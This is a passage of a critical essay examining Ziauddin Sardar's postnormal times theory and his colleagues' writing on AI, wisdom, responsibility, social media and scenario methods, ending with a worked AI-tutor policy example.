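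Sardar's better arguments concern character and responsibility. He asks whose wisdom engineers would teach a machine: Aristotle's practical wisdom, the compassion of Jesus and Muhammad, or the riddles of the Buddha. He thinks wisdom also needs love, humility, patience and forgiveness. Following the philosopher Shannon Vallor, he argues that only people can take responsibility for a decision, even one an AI system made. He does expect AI to help find new medical treatments, and perhaps help people make better decisions.

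### Wisdom without sages

Sardar thinks neither AI nor any individual can be wise enough, so he treats wisdom as "a collective, communal, enterprise". Communities with shared values would pool what their members know, consider the ethics of new technologies, and sometimes decide to leave things alone. They would also rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living in a culture and can't easily put into words, and on "handheld" knowledge from listening, reflection and contact with nature.

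His classical sources give this idea limited support. The Qur'anic verse he quotes describes wisdom as God's gift to those He chooses, and most of the figures he admires are individual sages. Rumi's story about several men feeling an elephant in the dark supports the idea better. One touches the leg and thinks it is a pillar, and another touches the ear and thinks it is a fan. None of them is wise alone, but they could work out the truth by combining their reports.

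The story also shows how Sardar differs from Ackoff. Both deny that a machine can be wise, but Ackoff thought a single good manager could be, while Sardar thinks wisdom needs a group. Ackoff was also content to let computers produce information and knowledge. Sardar thinks the smog has already spoiled both, so a community that takes its facts from AI is at a disadvantage from the start.

### Does the argument depend on what machines can do?

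Part of Sardar's argument has aged badly. He writes that wisdom can't be reduced to a set of rules, but the language models he criticises learned from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. He also lists speaking Urdu among the kinds of tacit knowledge that AI could never acquire. Chatbots now hold conversations in Urdu. A defender could correctly reply that they haven't grown up in Lahore, but that changes the claim to one about living in a culture rather than speaking its language.

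The argument from responsibility depends only on what wisdom is. Suppose a hospital uses a program to allocate its last intensive-care beds, and the program's allocations save more lives than the doctors' would. On Sardar's view the program still isn't wise, because it can't answer to the families of the patients it turned away, and better results wouldn't change that. But its lack of wisdom doesn't settle whether the hospital should use it.

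Sardar's view implies that a person must answer for each decision. This fits his founding paper, in which he named accountability, along with humility and modesty, among the virtues that uncertain times require. But he also thinks people may never know how AI systems decide. A doctor who can't examine how a program reached its decision can still sign the form, but it is unclear what taking responsibility would then mean. Sardar's view needs an explanation of what people must be able to check before they can be responsible for a machine's decision, which he doesn't give.

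His communal definition creates another problem, because if no individual person is wise, a machine's failure to be wise on its own doesn't distinguish it from a person. The useful comparison is between a community that uses AI and one that doesn't. Nothing in Sardar's definition rules out that a program could make the group wiser by collecting every report about the elephant and pointing out where they conflict.

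Sardar's argument from responsibility also supports keeping people, rather than AI, in charge of important decisions. His view that wisdom is communal is a reason not to leave those decisions to the leaders of a few AI companies.

### The networks Sardar had left out

Ten years before the article on wisdom, three media scholars at the University of Melbourne said that Sardar's theory neglected knowledge. In *Postnormal network futures*, a reply to his founding paper, Cubitt, Hassan and Volkmer (2010) wrote that knowledge was moving out of individual minds and into technical networks. Their main example was Google, which had just threatened to leave China after a cyberattack. They argued that China's government put the nation first and the United States put the market first, while Google mostly wanted information. Google scanned library books at a loss because it learned about language from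 the scans and from how people used them.

Cubitt and colleagues also noticed a danger in this. Google ran a game in which two strangers labelled the same picture and scored points when their labels matched. An unusual or inventive label scored nothing, so the database recorded the description that most people would give. Sardar later warned that AI would "define out of existence" minority perspectives and mystical understanding. The game shows how ordinary scoring could do this even if the engineers had no prejudice. His article would have been stronger if it had described a mechanism like this.

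The 2020 article fills about half of the gap. In it, Sardar describes knowledge as something that people, machines and algorithms produce together, and he explains how companies profit from it. He doesn't address the political half of the rejoinder, in which Cubitt and colleagues proposed treating networks as political agents alongside nations and markets. They imagined people and devices forming a single political body, and they thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Sardar wants wisdom to be "communal and networked", but he never asks whether the machines in the network should have any standing of their own. He probably thinks they shouldn't, since they can't be responsible for anything, but he should make that argument to his critics.

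### Speed and the Singularity

Sardar added AI to his account of technology late. Sardar (2015), in *Postnormal Artefacts*, divided the period since 1920 into classic, modern, postmodern and postnormal times and gave typical products and ideas for each. Postnormal times begin in 2005, when "to google" had become a common verb. Their technology is "Human-Machine Synthesis, DNA editing, Drones, Cyborgs", their wars involve militarised robots, and their typical film is *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. AI isn't in the technology entry, but it is in the version for the centre's exhibition. Sardar said that the list described trends already under way and made no predictions, though this was less true of cyborgs.

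Sardar is more hostile in *On the Nature of Time in Postnormal Times*, where he argues that AI and other new technologies shrink the gap between present and future, so that people feel the future has already arrived and stop looking for alternatives. He also links speed to what he calls "implicit fascism". He cites as evidence the Italian Futurists, early twentieth-century artists who worshipped fast machines, glorified war and despised women. In a 1909 novel by their leader, Filippo Marinetti, a king builds an immortal mechanical son. Sardar sees the same dream in the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will soon improve itself explosively and merge with humanity. He compares it to the Christian rapture, with technology in place of God.

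The comparison may explain why the idea appeals to people, but it can't show whether machines will improve themselves quickly. That depends on computing, money and research. The link between speed and fascism is weaker still. By Sardar's own account, the purpose of going fast matters more than the speed. He praises the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines, when scientists around the world ran several stages of testing at once, and writes that speed is essential for dealing with climate change.

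### Chatbots, bullshit and survival

In their introduction to the second *Postnormal Times Reader*, which IIIT published in 2024, Sardar and Miah call ChatGPT "a distinctively postnormal phenomenon" and expect it to unsettle education and journalism. They also write that OpenAI has "metamorphized into ChatGPT", although OpenAI is a company and ChatGPT is a product it released in November 2022.

Some commentators had called the chatbot's output "fluent bullshit", and Sardar and Miah discuss the term by drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. They write that bullshit deliberately makes false claims, which is closer to Frankfurt's account of lying. For Frankfurt, a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a claim is true. Sardar had explained this distinction correctly in 2020. Frankfurt's definition also suits a chatbot better, because a system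 that produces plausible sentences can be wrong without intending to deceive.

They add that the public hardly minds ChatGPT's "high probability of incorrect answers". They cite no error rate or survey. The remark also describes the chatbots of about 2023, so it is a poor guide to the much more capable models of 2026. But a more capable model can still be biased. In a blog post on chatbots and Islamic law for the research centre ZMO, Eline Marie Holm writes that general-purpose models "tend to omit or distort Islamic perspectives" because their training data are mostly English and Western. That supports Sardar's complaint about bias in a field he cares about, and a student asking about Islamic law may have no easy way to spot the distortion.

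In the introduction, Sardar and Miah also make the most alarming claim about AI in these writings, that generative AI and "machine superintelligence" could threaten human survival, but they don't explain how. Two pages later, a list of dangers from the economist Pranab Bardhan ends with "unaligned" AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values), after nuclear destruction, climate collapse and engineered pandemics. Bardhan is writing about how insecurity tempts people towards authoritarian rule. His point would hold even if the fear of AI were exaggerated, so it can't support the claim about survival.

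Sardar's quarterly, *Critical Muslim*, devoted its issue 34 to artificial things of every kind, from grass to intelligence. *The Fire of AI*, a more religious and apparently later piece in the quarterly, compares AI to the fire from which God made Iblis, the Qur'anic figure who refused to bow to Adam. It argues that AI is unlikely to overthrow humanity, and that the real danger is the loss of stewardship, the duty to care for the world and answer for one's choices. An AI judge, for instance, might give consistent rulings but couldn't show mercy. A court could partly meet this objection by letting a human judge reduce any sentence, if the judge had the time and confidence to disagree with the machine.

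## What have his colleagues said about AI and other new technologies?

Sardar's colleagues have written more about how technology affects its users than about whether a machine could be wise. In the most detailed example, *Infectious Connectivity*, Sweeney (2015) applied the three tomorrows to the World Wide Web and wrote a scenario for each. Sardar later reprinted the chapter in *The Postnormal Times Reader*.

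### An illness that spread online

Sweeney wanted to know whether the web could spread a mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a group without a physical cause. He called this "infectious connectivity" and broadened the term to include the urge to refresh a social media feed. State investigators had concluded that such an illness occurred in Le Roy, New York, where a group of teenagers at a high school developed tics, spasms and stutters in 2011. About 20 people had symptoms at the peak. One patient was a 36-year-old nurse who had no direct contact with the students but had followed the story on social media.

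Sweeney's black elephant was small children's use of screens. In a 2013 survey of 2,403 parents, 86 per cent said they had used a smartphone to calm or occupy an upset child, and American paediatricians were already advising against screens for children under two. His black swan was a non-state group that used ordinary websites as a weapon against people's nervous systems. His black jellyfish, an animal he had added to the theory himself, was electromagnetic hypersensitivity, a condition in which people report headaches, fatigue and burning sensations near phones and other devices. In blinded trials, their symptoms don't track their real exposure, and the best predictor is the belief that a device is switched on. Sweeney asked what would happen if 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the world's population felt the same way.

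The scenarios join these three into one story. A language-learning app for small children becomes a global success in 2018, and a year later thousands of children in 27 countries have spasms or become nearly catatonic. More than a decade later, leaked documents show that a government helped develop the technology behind the app and then lost it in a cyberattack. Finally, an extremist group announces an attack on New York with an invisible weapon. Thousands of healthy people feel ill, and many move to rural camps that ban electronics.

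The last scenario is the cleverest because the weapon doesn't need to exist. Parts of it seem more plausible now than they did in 2015. In 2020 people in Britain set fire to phone masts after rumours linked 5G to Covid-19. During the pandemic, clinics in several countries saw a surge of teenagers with sudden tics, many of whom had been watching TikTok videos of people with similar symptoms. However, Sweeney started from a warning he quoted from the sociologist Robert Bartholomew, that social media could cause a far larger or even global outbreak. He used the three tomorrows to turn that warning into a vivid story.

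His evidence about children is weaker. The survey came from an online coupon site and shows only that parents hand their phones to their children. Sweeney also criticised One Laptop per Child, a charity that left boxes of tablets in two Ethiopian villages in 2012 to see whether children could teach themselves to read. He thought it had taken little care over how the devices might affect children. But the firmest result he cites is that a project with 570,000 laptops in Uruguay made no difference to reading and maths scores.

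A year earlier, in 2014, Sweeney had published an article in *Futures* on geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. The article is on the reading list on CPPFS's project site. Its title refers to "global weirding", the physicist Amory Lovins's name for the strange effects of planetary change. In the internet chapter, Sweeney also recalls that the United States secretly seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to make rain and disrupt supply routes. He wanted to show that governments had already tried things that sound like science fiction.

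### Spies, oil wells and too much data

*Intelligence in Postnormal Times* (2017), by Jordi Serra del Pino and Sardar, is about government intelligence agencies, which gather, analyse and report information to meet objectives set by their governments. Digital tools have increased the amount of information so much that agencies now need the same tools to sort it. Serra and Sardar call these tools "valuable, albeit imperfect". They argue that when a question is about the future, more data can make analysts worse off by giving them false confidence.

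That argument still applies well to recent AI. A program that scans every intercepted message may detect a plot that human analysts would have missed, but it can't detect an intention that nobody has formed yet.

Serra and Sardar also discuss BP's Deepwater Horizon rig, which drilled for oil in the Gulf of Mexico, and Spain's Castor project, which stored gas under the Mediterranean seabed. In both cases, they write, the companies assumed in their safety studies that the work would go to plan. The BP well caused a huge oil spill, and a later study attributed more than 300 earth tremors to Castor. In their view, nobody had questioned whether the projects were necessary or the technology was right.

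This question is worth asking about AI, because a company can test thoroughly whether its system does a job without ever asking whether a machine should do that job. But asking it probably would not have prevented the oil spill. Investigators found that the cement was bad and that the crew had misread a pressure test, and more careful routine work could have dealt with both problems.

The paper is more convincing about attempts to control social media. The New York Police Department used Twitter in the hope of getting pictures of smiling officers with members of the public, but people posted photographs of police brutality. The Dutch intelligence service took questions on Twitter in April 2013, answering serious ones seriously and mocking ones with irony, which made it seem more human. The CIA opened its own account with a joke about its secrecy. Serra and Sardar conclude that trying to control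 such a network usually makes matters worse. Three Twitter accounts are weak evidence for a general rule, although any press office would recognise the problem.

### Algorithms and smartphones

CPPFS organised a two-day conference called "Digital Futures" in November 2019, and Mayo wrote about digital culture in a chapter of IIIT's *Emerging Epistemologies*. He argues that people no longer share a way of deciding what is true. He says websites and search engines track their users, show them more of what they seem to want, and sell the data to other companies. In his account, users go round in loops that confirm what they already believe, even though the internet looks like an "infinite savannah".

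Mayo illustrates the change by pairing older digital habits with newer ones. People used to take selfies, and now software can make a video of someone doing something they never did. In the other two pairs, people who used to watch or judge are now observed themselves. Customers track their parcels, while sellers track and rate their customers. Television viewers once voted for contestants by phone, and Disney has since researched machine learning that reads the faces of cinema audiences from moment to moment.

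Mayo's longest example counts against his claim about loops. After the actor Alyssa Milano invited women to write "me too" in October 2017, people used the hashtag nearly a million times in 48 hours. Many readers must have come across experiences they hadn't looked for and that didn't confirm their beliefs. The same platforms can evidently narrow or widen what people see, and Mayo doesn't explain what determines which happens.

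In his 2026 introduction to the theory, Mayo repeats the argument about algorithms and adds a commercial motive to the idea of manufactured normalcy. The sooner people treat a new device as ordinary, the sooner a company can sell them the next one. He writes that technologies "colonise our futures" in this way. His example is the smartphone, but the point applies to AI at least as well. Companies call their chatbots "assistants" and put them in message windows like those people use to write to friends. This makes the chatbots easy to adopt, but also makes people likely to forget how little they resemble an assistant or a friend.

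The book's opening chapters mention AI briefly. They list it among other worries, including the Metaverse and killer robots, and Mayo reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's "bold" claim that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation. Mayo also expects automation to create new kinds of work. He draws on the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who argues that technologies now mingle so closely with human bodies that the line between person and tool is blurred. Serra del Pino had taken up a related theme in "Posthumanos postnormales", an essay in a 2015 Barcelona collection that asked whether we are humans or posthumans.

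If the line is blurred, it matters who counts as a participant in a discussion. Mayo asks whether existing scenario methods leave room for polylogues "amongst humans, non- and un-humans". Animals, rivers and AI systems would all be obvious candidates. Sardar's Melbourne critics had already imagined people and devices as one political body in 2010.

### Super AI and wild boar

Jones places AI under two of the theory's animals in his chapter of *Emerging Epistemologies*. He lists the growing ethical questions about AI in organisations as a black jellyfish, along with a giant hybrid tumbleweed in California and the wild boar that crossed the Malacca Strait to a Malaysian island. He lists "super AI" as a black swan, along with a massive solar flare and the collapse of the Earth's magnetic field.

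The jellyfish label is apt. A program that sorts job applications looks like ordinary office software, and if one firm's copy unfairly rejects a good candidate, she can apply elsewhere. But if most firms in her field buy the same program, she may not get an interview anywhere, even though the program itself hasn't changed.

Super AI doesn't fit the black swan label, because a black swan is supposed to be something nobody expects. The leading AI companies say openly that they are trying to build superhuman systems, and many researchers expect them within a few years. If governments ignore those forecasts, super AI is a black elephant. Jones partly anticipates this objection, admitting that the improbability of black swans is debatable and that some of his examples may turn out to be elephants. But calling super AI a black swan still gives governments an excuse not to prepare for it.

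Some of his other remarks are more useful for AI policy, although he made them about science in general. He writes that what laboratories develop is "arguably everyone's business" and imagines private labs opening up to outside inquiry. He also recommends "dress rehearsals" for unexpected events. He points out that nuclear weapons have existed for only three generations, so nobody can estimate how long a civilisation that has them will last. Nobody can estimate this for a civilisation with superhuman AI either, because there is no track record to go on.

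### AI through the three tomorrows

Serra del Pino explained the theory's basic ideas by exploring how AI will affect society, in a conversation with Javier Jordán, host of *Estrategia*, the podcast of the Spanish-language site Global Strategy. He has also written about the centre's methods in "Building Scenarios with the Three Tomorrows" (2021) and "Postnormal Prometheus" (2023), an article in *Futures* on how to anticipate and navigate postnormal times.

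To illustrate the method, suppose an education ministry wants every primary school to use an AI tutor. The steps below are the centre's, the black swan and the idea of AI as a jellyfish come from Jones, and the other details are invented.

The ministry starts with the extended present by finding out how many pupils already use chatbots, what the tutors cost and what teachers think of them. The black elephant is that children may let the tutor do the work and learn less, as teachers have been saying for some time. This uncertainty is plain ignorance, so the ministry can reduce it by comparing classes with and without the tutor for a year.

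The familiar futures come from advertising and science fiction, in which every child has a patient private teacher. Nobody can know yet how well children who learned to read with a machine will read at 25. This ignorance is vincible, so the ministry should follow a group of them for years and keep some schools without machine tutors for comparison. The black swan is Jones's super AI, which could make a twenty-year curriculum plan pointless.

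For unthought futures, the ministry looks for something small that could escalate. Perhaps the tutoring program also marks essays and gives slightly higher marks to one style. Pupils learn to write in that style, the company trains the next version on their essays, and the bias grows. After a few years, teachers may mistake that style for good writing. Marks influence how pupils write their next essay, which the ministry overlooked because it assumed that marks only measure the essay already written.

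### What would a policymaker gain?

An ordinary list of AI risks for schools would include cheating, bias, privacy and dependence on one supplier, and a good one might include the essay problem. The exercise adds a different response to each kind of ignorance: a one-year trial for the first danger, a long study for the second, and an argument about the purpose of marking for the third. This is more useful than a list with "monitor" next to every item. But the exercise doesn't include estimates of how likely or serious each danger is, so a ministry that could afford only one response wouldn't know which to choose.

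The centre would probably reply that it doesn't aim to rank risks. Serra and Sardar want analysts to question their basic assumptions and to hear from many more people. They argue that a complex situation can only be understood through complex means, and that "quality emerges from variety". In the case of the AI tutor, the supplier's tests may well miss problems that other people know about. A rural teacher might know that the school's internet fails every afternoon, and a ten-year-old might know how to trick the tutor into giving the answer.

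This is good advice, but a ministry could follow it without postnormal times theory. Serra and Sardar credit the intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin with the proposals that agencies should seek dissenting opinions and appoint devil's advocates. In an essay in Sardar's *Reader*, Ravetz describes hazop, a similar method that engineers use for chemical plants. A team goes through each operation and asks what would happen if any quantity fell outside its expected range. Ravetz adds that major accidents still happen.

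Questioning an assumption also helps only if it leads to a better belief. In their account of Iraq, Serra and Sardar criticise Western governments for assuming that most Iraqis are Shia, and say that about 60 per cent are Sunni. Most estimates put the Shia in the majority, so the assumption they rejected was correct. A ministry that invites more people to discuss its AI tutor would still need someone who knows the subject to check what they say.
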